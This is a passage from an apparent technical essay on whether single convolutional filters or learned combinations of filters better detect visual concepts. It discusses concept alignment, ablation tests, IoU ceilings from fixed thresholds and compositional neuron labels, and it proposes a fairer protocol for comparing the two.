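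In vision, the evidence on neurons and autoencoder features mostly concerns how cleanly a unit matches one kind of picture. Sparse autoencoder units do this better than CLIP's neurons, and no DINOv2 neuron is specific to a single ImageNet class. But a clean unit can still miss most examples of a concept, as the "living room" latent did in French, so we can't tell from these results how much lower a sparse probe on such units would score. Choosing an autoencoder for the comparison is also hard because, as Chiaburu and colleagues found, the standard measures of autoencoder quality don't predict how well a description fits a unit. To find out, a vision researcher would have to train sparse probes on the filters and on the latents, along with a dense probe, and score all three on the same held-out images.

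## Whether the extra score reflects the concept and whether the network uses it

A filter combination can still outscore the best single filter after a researcher has limited the number of weights, subtracted a control score and tested on new images. Even then, the extra score may come from context, such as the grass under a cow. If it does come from the cow, the later layers of the network may not use the signal that the probe detects.

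In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) use "concept alignment" to mean how closely a probe captures the intended concept rather than things that tend to appear with it. A probe can be accurate on held-out images and still have poor concept alignment.

### How a grass filter can raise accuracy but not IoU

Suppose a test set has 200 pictures, half of them with cows. The cow filter responds to every cow but also to dogs, and the grass filter responds only to grass:

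| Pictures | Number | Cow filter | Grass filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 80 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cow elsewhere | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog indoors | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass, no animal | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None of these | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cow filter alone classifies 160 pictures correctly (80%) and the grass filter alone 150 (75%). A probe that adds the two and predicts "cow" when the sum exceeds 1.5 classifies 180 correctly (90%). This 10-point gain carries over to new pictures as long as cows and grass appear together just as often in them. But the probe misses every cow that isn't on grass, including the 20 that the cow filter detected.

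In a segmentation task, the same two filters give a different result. Suppose a cow covers 200 pixels of a picture and the cow filter marks 150 pixels, 90 of them on the cow. The filter's IoU is 90/260, or 0.35. The grass filter marks 300 other pixels, all on the pasture. If the probe gives both filters positive weights, it marks 450 pixels and its IoU falls to 90/560, or 0.16. The probe does best by ignoring the grass filter, so the combination scores no higher than the cow filter alone.

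A grass filter can raise IoU in a different way, by removing the cow filter's false positives. If it also fired on the 60 pixels that the cow filter wrongly marks, a negative weight would remove them and raise the IoU to 90/200, or 0.45. The grass then helps to locate the cow's outline, which is closer to what the researcher wanted to measure. Gaps in whole-image classification are therefore more susceptible to context than gaps in segmentation, although backgrounds affect segmentation probes too.

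### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from context and other correlated features. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 object concepts from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images and covers at least 1% of the image. Their standard probe had about 100,000 weights, one for every filter at every position in a late layer. They trained it on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. A probe that large can fit any labelling of 100 images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training images.

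For each concept, they also built a deliberately misaligned probe. For "horse", the procedure is as follows.

1. Train a standard probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for pictures of horses.
3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 false positives as the "horse" pictures and uses the original 50 pictures without horses as the negatives.
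4. Test both probes on 100 new pictures with horses and 100 without.

The second probe was trained without any pictures labelled as containing a horse. Averaged over the 148 concepts, such probes reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones, so they kept 24 of the 31 percentage points by which the standard probes beat guessing. The weights of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together, had a similarity of 0.44.

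This is strong evidence that high accuracy doesn't establish alignment, but weaker evidence about how much of the accuracy comes from backgrounds. Some of the false positives for "horse" may show cows, from which a probe can learn real features of horses, such as hooves and long legs. Others may contain an unlabelled horse. Part of the similarity between the weights also comes from the setup, since the two probes share their negative pictures and the standard probe selected the other's positive ones.

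#### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to report alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the researcher replaces the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that don't contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by their pasture should do badly on it.

The probe's output can be split into contributions from each position in the activation maps. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls on the labelled object.

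Augmentation robustness measures how much the probe's reading changes when the picture changes but the object stays, for instance when the researcher mirrors the picture, removes its colour, adds noise or swaps its background:

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the activations. R is 1 if the change does not affect the probe's output.

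They compared probes trained to classify whole images with probes trained to segment the object. They also tested versions with one weight per filter, which pool each filter's map over its positions. These are some of the results, with accuracies in percent:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, weight per position | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
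| Classification, weight per filter | 84.8 | 57.1 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation, weight per position | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, weight per filter | 72.8 | 60.7 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The classification probes lost more than 25 points on new backgrounds and ended up only slightly better than guessing. The segmentation probes started lower but lost much less. Using one weight per filter made the classification probes better on all four measures, even though they had far fewer weights.

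These measures are more useful for comparing similar probes than as absolute scores. Pasting an object onto a random background creates unnatural edges, so hard accuracy can fall even for a probe that ignores the background. If a probe's evidence is spread evenly over the picture, its segmentation score equals the share of the picture that the object covers, so the score depends on the object's size. A random direction in 100,000 dimensions would have a robustness of about 0.997, so a value of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks.

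The study didn't include single-filter probes, so it doesn't show whether context helps a combination more than it helps the best filter. The best-scoring filter may itself be a context filter. If grass appeared in 90% of cow pictures and 10% of the others, the grass filter in the worked example would score 90% and replace the cow filter as the best one.

### Ruling out a simpler concept

A probe may also detect a simpler property that the concept always involves. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) considered this possibility in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* for "high-low frequency", their name for a transition from a finely detailed region to a smooth one, such as fur against a plain wall. Every such transition is also a boundary, so a probe could score well just by detecting boundaries.

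Konz and colleagues took the ImageNet images that most strongly activated known high-low frequency neurons in another network, InceptionV1. They collected boundary images in the same way, using 57 neurons that detect boundaries or curves. Then they trained new probes on ResNet-18 networks to tell the two sets of images apart. These probes were about 75% to 90% accurate, depending on the layer, and the researchers conclude that their original probes could distinguish the concept from simple boundaries.

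The conclusion goes a little too far. The new probes show that the network's activations contain the difference between the two sets, but the original probes were trained against random images and didn't need to use that difference. Running the original probes on the boundary images would be a more direct test. The validation set also had only 20 images, so each image changed the score by five percentage points.

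Konz and colleagues also trained k-sparse probes for "snake". The training images that most influenced these probes nearly all had a honeycomb texture resembling snake scales, and they differed from the images that most influenced the dense probe. Sparse and dense probes can therefore rely on different features of the same concept. In that case, comparing their scores means comparing a detector of scales with a detector of something broader.

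### How the labelled images shape the probe

The context a probe can use depends on the images the researcher chooses. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in one scene classifier, once with each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A score gap for "horse" could therefore be measured from a different best filter in each dataset.

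Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on ADE20k and Pascal separately. The probes had a mean AUC above 85%, but the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. They suspect that differences between the datasets explain the low similarity. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still detect similar things. In the earlier example of two strongly correlated filters, the weights from samples A and B have a cosine similarity of −0.59, yet the errors in the two probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.82. Testing each probe on the other probe's dataset would better show how much they differ. Konz and colleagues give some evidence of this kind. They abandoned Broden because probes trained on it did not generalise well to ImageNet images.

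Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared how easily a linear model learns concepts with how well a network recognises the scenes those concepts are meant to explain. Using average precision adjusted for how common each category is, they found a median of 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The scene "kitchen" scored 33.9%, while the concepts "stove" and "refrigerator" scored 18.2% and 8.8%.

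If "bed" is harder to learn than "bedroom", a probe may predict "bed" by detecting that the picture shows a bedroom, rather than by detecting the bed itself. A combination of filters has more ways to do this than a single filter.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The scene scores come from a network trained on those scenes, while the concept scores come from linear probes on a network trained for other tasks. Broden's concepts also include small objects with few examples.

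### Ablation as a test of use

A probe can show that a concept is predictable from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the final layers, a linear probe could accurately predict the count from the activations for individual patches. But replacing those activations with ones from other inputs had little effect on the network's answer, apparently because the network had already collected the count elsewhere. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly predictable from the activations for patches with objects, but changing those activations did affect the answer.

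The usual test of use is ablation, which removes something from the network's activations, runs the later layers on what remains and measures the damage. For a score gap, there are three relevant things to remove:

- **The best filter.** Set its activation map to zero for every picture.
- **The chosen set of filters.** Set all of their maps to zero.
- **The probe's direction.** Scale the probe's weights to length 1, call the result ŵ, and replace the activations h with h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

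If two filters have activations (3, 1) and the probe direction is ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the probe's output is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations leaves (1.44, −1.08), for which the probe's output is 0. The researcher would then check how much more this hurt the network's recognition of, say, dog breeds than of other classes.

Comparing the damage from the three ablations can suggest a distributed encoding even when each filter carries the whole concept. Take the sixteen noisy copies of a dog filter from the toy examples, and suppose the next layer adds them up and outputs "dog" when the total exceeds 8. Its accuracy is 97.7%. Removing one filter lowers this only to 97.3%, but removing the probe's direction makes the total always 0 and lowers accuracy to 50%.

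### Removing single filters and sets of filters

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the filters that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network depends on. They gave each filter an index of how class-specific it was:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. They then removed each filter and measured the change in the network's loss on test images.

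In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the index and the damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more class-specific filters tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly class-specific units might be misleading.

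They measured the loss over all classes, which can hide damage to a single class. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and can no longer recognise one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore repeated the experiment class by class. They removed one filter that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

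Zhou and colleagues also removed filters greedily, each time choosing the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of filters had a negligible effect. The greedy search chose filters to maximise the drop in accuracy, possibly on the same images that gave the final scores, so the reported drop may be somewhat inflated.

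Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking filters on training images and measuring the damage on validation images. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. The score was balanced accuracy at telling one class from all the others. These are the results for "ski resort":

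| Filters removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

The four most important filters respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered the network's accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

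This is good evidence that the network relies on more than one filter for each class, though only on a small share of them. It is weaker evidence about a concept such as "snow", because Bau and colleagues ranked the filters by how much removing them damaged recognition of a scene class. The network may recognise a class by combining separate concepts, as it did with the fur and muzzle filters in the toy example. They also removed 20 filters that matched trees from a network that generates pictures. This erased more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches and left other objects largely intact.

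### Removing directions

Removing any direction from a layer could reduce accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing single filters does more damage than removing arbitrary directions. They randomly rotated the filter axes of AlexNet's conv5 layer and of a late layer in ResNet-18, removed the new axes one at a time, and recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any class for each axis. The drops were larger for the original filters than for the rotated axes, so the networks depend on individual filters more than on arbitrary directions, at least for particular classes.

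However, a random direction is a weak baseline. A combination probe learns its direction from labelled images of the concept. Comparing it with the best filter would require removing each from the same layer and measuring the damage to the same concept. Recent vision studies seem to have done only parts of this comparison.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) removed the direction that a linear probe uses to read distance from the camera in a vision transformer. The probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But a probe must fail when its direction is removed, whether or not the network uses that direction. The paper responds that the error rises smoothly as more of the direction is removed. That would happen with any linear probe, since removing a fraction of the direction shrinks the probe's reading by the same fraction.

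*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed single sparse autoencoder features in an aircraft classifier. On average, suppressing one of eight selected features everywhere in the picture lowered the network's raw score for the correct aircraft by 0.098 and the probability by less than 0.001. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the evidence is distributed over several features and locations, but redundant copies or a poor choice of features could also explain the small drop.

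In image generators, the effect of switching off neurons matched to a concept depends on the concept. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) switched off such neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. With 23 "Van Gogh" neurons off, the model no longer produced images in his style, though some unrelated images also changed. With 14 "dog" neurons off, it still drew dogs. The paper attributes this to the remaining information being spread across the network, but the search may have missed some important neurons.

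The closest recent comparison of a feature with probe directions is *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Removing a feature aligned with a concept left one model's success rate at 93%, while removing probe directions made its attempts fail. The probes seem to have predicted continuous quantities rather than object categories, so the two ablations probably removed different information.

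A language-model study compares a direction with sets of features for the same probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports how often each ablation changed the model's response to a statement:

| What was removed | Responses changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that align with the probe and strongly affect the output | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
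| Random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe had about half the effect of an equally large set chosen partly for its influence on the output. If vision networks behave similarly, the filters with the largest probe weights may not be the ones that influence the output most. A small drop after removing them would then understate how much the network relies on a few filters.

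### Copies, backup routes and unnatural activations

Ablation can understate the importance of filters that duplicate each other. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit ablation could explain conflicting results about class-specific units. Removing units one at a time can lead to different conclusions than removing them cumulatively, because the remaining copies can compensate for one missing unit but not for the whole group.

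Training affects how many copies of the same information a network stores. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by storing copies in several directions. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on its conv5 filters, removing any one of those filters did much less damage to individual classes. Removing a conv4 filter did more damage, so some of the class-specific information seems to have moved to the layer below. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and is common in later networks, also reduced the damage from removing single filters.

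Removing a probe's direction doesn't necessarily remove the concept. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which a layer holds two copies of a label y, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The removal makes the network fail if the next layer uses the first copy and has no effect if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y.

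The same thing happened in the paper's experiments on small sequence models. In a task that involved tracking the depth of nested brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe could read the depth as well as before. The paper therefore recommends removing one probe direction after another until no linear probe can do better than guessing. Removing all of those directions reduced the relative accuracy of two larger, pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. This method can still miss information that only a non-linear probe can read.

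Removing a probe's direction can also add a signal to filters that the probe uses only to cancel noise. If a probe detects dogs by subtracting a grass filter from a filter that responds to both dogs and grass, removing the probe's direction changes the activations for a dog indoors from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the grass filter now has a dog signal.

An ablation can also do damage by producing activations that never occur in the intact network. In the two-filter example, removing the direction gave one filter a value of −1.08, although AlexNet's filters never output negative values. Such a value may change the later layers' output in ways unrelated to the missing concept.

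Even for a single filter, the effect of removing it depends on the value that replaces its output. Morcos and colleagues found that setting filters to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation, probably because many filters output 0 on most pictures. A filter that outputs 20 on 5% of pictures and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never produces.

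Removing a direction does little if the activations hardly vary along it. This can happen when a researcher rescales the filters before training the probe and then converts the weights back, because the conversion gives large weights to filters that barely vary. *Refit the Probe* found a case in which the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing that direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the full set of directions that carried the label eliminated almost all of its accuracy.

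## How to compare a single filter with a combination fairly

Background tests and ablations can explain part of the score gap between a single filter and a combination, but the size of the gap depends on what the researchers let each one fit. Even the large comparison by Fong and Vedaldi did not test the two on equal terms.

### What each side could fit

| Task and side | Input | Fitted numbers | How they chose it |
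|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, single filter | map cut at the filter's top 0.5% | none | highest IoU on training images |
| Segmentation, combination | the same kind of map for all 256 filters | 256 weights | lowest training loss |
| Classification, single filter | average activation | a weight and a bias | largest absolute weight in the full probe |
| Classification, combination | average activations of all filters | 256 weights and a bias | lowest training loss |

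In segmentation, the single filter has no parameters fitted to the concept. Its threshold depends on its activations over the whole dataset and is the same for every concept. Suppose a filter's activation is 6 on close-up dogs and 3 on distant dogs, and its threshold is 5. The filter misses every distant dog. A combination can find them by giving weight to a second filter, but the first filter could also find them if its threshold were 2.5. Part of the combination's advantage then comes from the single filter's threshold, although it looks like evidence that the network needs two filters to detect dogs.

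The curve of score against number of filters has the same problem at its left end, where it uses only one filter. In their supplement, Fong and Vedaldi explain that the score there can differ from the best filter's score because the curve sometimes uses a different filter and also gives it a fitted weight. But by their own formula, this weight can't work as a threshold. The filter's map contains only zeros and ones, so any positive weight produces the same mask, and a negative weight produces an empty one. The curve therefore doesn't show how well a single filter could do with a threshold fitted to the concept.

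The classification comparison is fairer in this respect, because the single filter and the combination both get a bias as well as their weights. But the single filter is chosen for having the largest weight in the full probe, and such a filter can do badly alone. The clearest sign of this is that six of the chosen conv1 filters scored below 50%. The conv2 filter chosen for television monitors also fell just below 50%. The conv1 filter for trains scored 0.44. If the combination had scored 0.70, the gap would be 0.26, but 0.06 of that would only reflect how far the chosen filter fell below chance.

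The computation needed to find a better filter doesn't justify using a poor one. Fitting all 256 filters separately involves 512 parameters, about twice as many as the full probe has, and the 256 small problems are easy to solve.

The scores also leave out some mistakes. For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi compute the IoU only over images that contain the concept, so a "train" mask on a picture without a train does not lower the score. Filter 96 is the best conv5 filter for "train", but Fong and Vedaldi report that the 26 pictures that activated it most contained no trains. Most of the top pictures for the learned combination did contain trains or things that look like them, such as buses. The IoU does not reflect this difference.

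The supplement counts how many concepts have a detector, but its counts for single filters and combinations are not comparable because it uses an IoU cut-off of 0.04 for single filters and 0.20 for combinations.

### The ceiling set by the fixed threshold

The fixed threshold also limits how high a single filter can score. Neither Fong and Vedaldi nor Bau and colleagues give this limit, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Let τ be the share of positions where the filter fires, which is 0.005, and let p be the share of all pixels in the dataset that belong to the concept. In the best case, every pixel the filter marks belongs to the concept. If p is larger than τ, the intersection is then τ and the union is p, so

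IoU ≤ τ / p = 0.005 / p

The limit is approximate because enlarging the coarse maps changes the marked area a little. With k filters that never fire in the same place, the marked area can reach kτ, and the ceiling rises to kτ/p, up to a maximum of 1. The last column of the table gives the score of a mask that covers every pixel, assuming that the concept appears in every picture.

| Share of all pixels | Ceiling for one filter | Fewest filters that could cover the concept | IoU of a mask that covers everything |
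|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 19 | 0.091 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 40 | 0.20 |

For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a flawless filter scores 0.10 and ten flawless filters together score 1.00. The combination could therefore score ten times higher even though each of its filters responds only to the concept.

This limit doesn't explain the gap for a typical object. The average object class in Broden has 491 images out of more than 60,000, or about 0.8%. Even if the object filled half of each of those images, it would cover only 0.4% of all pixels. One filter could mark all of those pixels, so the ceiling is 1. The limit matters for concepts that are both common and large, such as sky and walls.

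When several concepts share a filter, its maximum IoU for each one is lower. Suppose dogs, cats and sheep each cover 0.4% of the pixels, and one filter marks 0.5% of the pixels, divided evenly among the three. It then marks at most 0.17% of the pixels as dogs, so its IoU for "dog" can't exceed 0.42. With a looser threshold, it could mark all three animals completely.

#### Whether the ceiling explains the gains for colours

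This limit affects colours more than any other concepts. Broden's pixels are divided among eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels, which gives a ceiling of 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't have a detector by the 0.04 standard, however well a filter responds to it.

Fong and Vedaldi report that combinations score up to four times as high as single filters on colours, and take this as evidence that single filters don't encode even simple concepts optimally. The gain could also come from marking a larger area. If the 256 filters of conv5 each fired at 0.5% of positions, independently of each other and of the colours in the picture, a combination with only positive weights would mark every position where at least one filter fires, which is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁶, or 72% of the picture. For a colour that covers 9.1% of the picture, its IoU would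 be about 0.088. That is 60% higher than the score of a perfect colour filter at the fixed threshold, even though the combination contains no information about colour. If the best real filter reached 0.022, which is 40% of the perfect filter's score, this combination would score four times as high.

Some of the published results fit this explanation. The segmentation score peaked at 128 filters for colours but at 8 for materials and parts, whose concepts cover far less of the dataset on average. Fong and Vedaldi also report that the best single conv1 filter for grey has an IoU of 0.0038. A filter that fired at random would get about 0.0048 for a colour that covers a tenth of the pixels. The top 0.5% of a conv1 filter's activations probably lie on strong edges and vivid colours, so no filter can mark grey areas at this threshold, even if its weaker activations would help to identify them.

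The scores for other colours fit less well. The best conv1 filter for red reaches 0.0976, which is possible only if red covers no more than about 5% of the pixels. This suggests that the filter comes fairly close to its ceiling. A weighted sum of colour filters should also detect colours better than one filter, because it can subtract a filter for orange from a filter for red. So the ceiling could explain much of the gain for colours, but only refitting the thresholds would show how much.

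Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% of positions. At looser thresholds, more filters matched colours, textures and large regions. Two filters that respond to paintings and to horses at the usual threshold matched "brown" best at looser ones. This supports the idea that a looser threshold raises single-filter scores for colours. Fitted thresholds can mislead, though, because a mask that covers everything has an IoU equal to the colour's share of positions, whatever the filter responds to. Researchers who fit the threshold should therefore report the score of the all-covering mask as a baseline.

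### Handicaps of the combination

Other features of the setup make the combination look worse than it is. For segmentation, the researchers choose the single filter with the highest IoU, which is also the measure they report. They fit the combination with a different measure, a loss that gives pixels of the concept more weight when the concept is small. If the concept covers 1% of the average picture, a pixel inside it counts 99 times as much as one outside it. The combination then lowers its loss by marking any position where the chance of the concept being there is above 1%, which can reduce its IoU.

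If an object covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture and the combination marks 100 pixels, 60 of them on the object, its IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. Also marking a nearby region of 400 pixels that contains 20 more pixels of the object would lower the loss, because those 20 pixels count more in the loss than the 380 false ones. The IoU, however, would fall to 80/520, or 0.15. Fong and Vedaldi describe training with this loss as unstable for objects that cover less than 1% of the picture.

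They attribute most of the other losses to overfitting on rare concepts, which is plausible for classification. In segmentation, the length of training could also matter. They trained every probe for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 64 images, so a concept with 50 training images gets 30 updates, while one with 50,000 gets more than 23,000. A probe that stops training too early can do as badly on validation images as one that has overfit. Scores on the training images would distinguish the two, since only an overfit probe does well there. The published details also don't mention a penalty on large weights, the usual protection against overfitting.

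Searching for the best of 256 filters inflates the single filter's score on the images used for the search, but it can also pick a poor filter by chance. The comparison can therefore favour either the single filter or the combination, and the published scores don't show whether the true gap for a given concept is larger or smaller than the reported one.

### Combining labels instead of filters

Researchers can also improve the match between a filter and a concept by changing the concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes single units by logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It studies the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, with the usual threshold of 0.5%. For each unit, a beam search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept using AND, OR or NOT,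 keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, unit 106 matches "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raises this to 0.12 and a ten-concept formula to 0.17, by adding concepts such as pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluding football fields. The unit apparently detects sports fields in general.

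Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, call describing one channel with a formula of several concepts the inverse of combining channels for one concept. The two approaches share a confound, because a longer formula can always do at least as well as a shorter one on the images used for the search, just as a larger probe can. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts to choose from, which allows about 2.4 million formulas of two concepts. Specifying one concept takes about 10 bits, while specifying a formula of ten takes roughly 115. Mu and Andreas appear to have searched for the formulas and scored them on the same images.

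The fixed threshold has a similar effect here, except that the label is now smaller than the mask. If bullrings cover 0.05% of the pixels and the unit fires on 0.5%, its IoU for "bullring" can't exceed 0.10, even if it fires on every bullring pixel. Adding "tennis court" to the label enlarges the label, just as adding a filter enlarges the mask.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. A rise in IoU therefore doesn't guarantee that the formula names one coherent thing. For example, *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape* turned out to describe vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

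*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes an algorithm that always finds the best formula, which beam search may miss. Even the best formula's score on one set of images can be partly due to chance. Researchers could search for the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half. They could also run the same search on randomly rotated axes to see how much the IoU rises there.

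Compositional labels also don't change the gap between a single filter's score and a combination's score for a fixed concept. Unit 106 still scores 0.05 for "bullring". The formula makes it easier to understand what the unit responds to, but its score of 0.17 is for a different concept, so it isn't comparable to a filter combination's score for "bullring".

### A protocol for the comparison

The following steps remove most of these problems. The order matters because each step relies on choices made in the earlier ones.

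1. Give both sides the same inputs, loss and fitted threshold. Use the filters' activations before any cut at 0.5%, and give every probe a bias, which acts as a threshold. Divide the images into three groups, for fitting, for choosing and for testing, with no near-duplicates across groups. For segmentation, also use the choosing images to set the final cut-off that gives each probe its highest IoU.

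2. Choose the best filter by its own score. Fit a weight and a bias for each of the 256 filters, compare the filters on the choosing images, and report the winner's score on the test images. Choose the combination's penalty and length of training on the same choosing images.

3. Measure the score at several values of k, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. At each k, try at least two ways of selecting filters and keep the one that does best on the choosing images. At k = 1, use the filter from step 2, so that the curve and the score gap start from the same place.

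4. Run the control task at each k. Where the concept covers enough classes, assign random labels to the classes and repeat steps 2 and 3, including the choice of filters. Average over about ten sets of random labels.

5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on randomly rotated axes. The rotation has to come before any thresholding. At k = 256, the score should hardly change, since the rotation loses no information. If it does change, there is probably a mistake in the code, or training has stopped too early.

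6. Report the uncertainty of the gap for every concept, along with the number of positive images in each group.

The uncertainty is easy to calculate for accuracy, because both probes classify the same test images. Let b be the number of images that only the combination gets right, c the number that only the single filter gets right, and n the total. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

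√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose there are 40 test images, with b = 8 and c = 4. The gap is 10 points and the standard error is 8.5 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. With 800 test images, b = 160 and c = 80, the gap is the same but the standard error is only 1.9 points.

IoU and average precision need a different method, the bootstrap. The researcher resamples the test images with replacement about a thousand times and recalculates the gap between the single filter and the combination each time to see how much it varies. If several images come from the same class, it is better to resample classes, because results on images of the same class tend to be similar. Repeating the whole procedure with a different split into training and test images also shows how much the result depends on the training images.

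A study of many concepts will find some gaps between combinations and single filters by chance. If combinations had no real advantage for any of the 1,189 concepts that Fong and Vedaldi tested, about 30 concepts would still have 95% intervals for the gap entirely above zero.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher studies the concept "outdoor object" in a layer with 256 filters. The dataset has 800 object classes, and half of them are normally found outdoors. Half of the 1,000 test images show outdoor objects. The numbers in this example are invented, but the scores for random labels and rotated axes are close to what independent filters would give.

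A researcher first chooses the filter with the largest weight in the combination's classifier. That filter scores 62% and the full combination scores 90%, a gap of 28 points. The researcher then fits a classifier to each filter separately and finds one that scores 76%, which reduces the gap to 14 points. Half of the original gap was there because the filter with the largest weight was not the best single filter.

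The rest of the protocol gives these results:

| Filters (k) | Real labels | Random labels for classes | Selectivity | Real labels, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 59% |
| 4 | 84% | 60% | 24 points | 67% |
| 16 | 88% | 64% | 24 points | 77% |
| 64 | 90% | 71% | 19 points | 86% |
| 256 | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 90% |

Going from one filter to 256 raises the score by 14 points on the real labels but by 18 on random labels. Comparing only the two ends of the curve would therefore give no reason to think the full combination does more than memorise classes.

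Going from one filter to four raises accuracy by 8 points on the real labels but only 3 on the random ones. The four-filter probe is right on 150 test images that the single filter gets wrong, and wrong on 70 that the single filter gets right. The standard error of the 8-point gap is 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 11. Subtracting the 3-point gain on random labels leaves about 5 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 8 if the gain is similar across the ten sets of random labels. The remaining gap is small, but memorised classes are unlikely to explain it.

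The rotated axes do much worse at small k. One rotated axis scores 59%, compared with 76% for one original filter, so the filter axes have a special role for this concept and it makes sense to count filters. The researcher can conclude that a few filters together indicate "outdoor object" better than the best of them alone. The curve does not support the claim that the concept is spread over 256 filters, since the last 240 add 2 points on real labels and 11 on random ones.

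The four filters might still respond to four kinds of outdoor object, such as cars, trees, boats and buildings. The researcher could check this by looking at which images activate each filter. One filter might also respond to the sky behind the objects, and none of the six steps would reveal that, because the test images have the same backgrounds as the training images. To find out, the researcher would need to replace the backgrounds and score the probes again.

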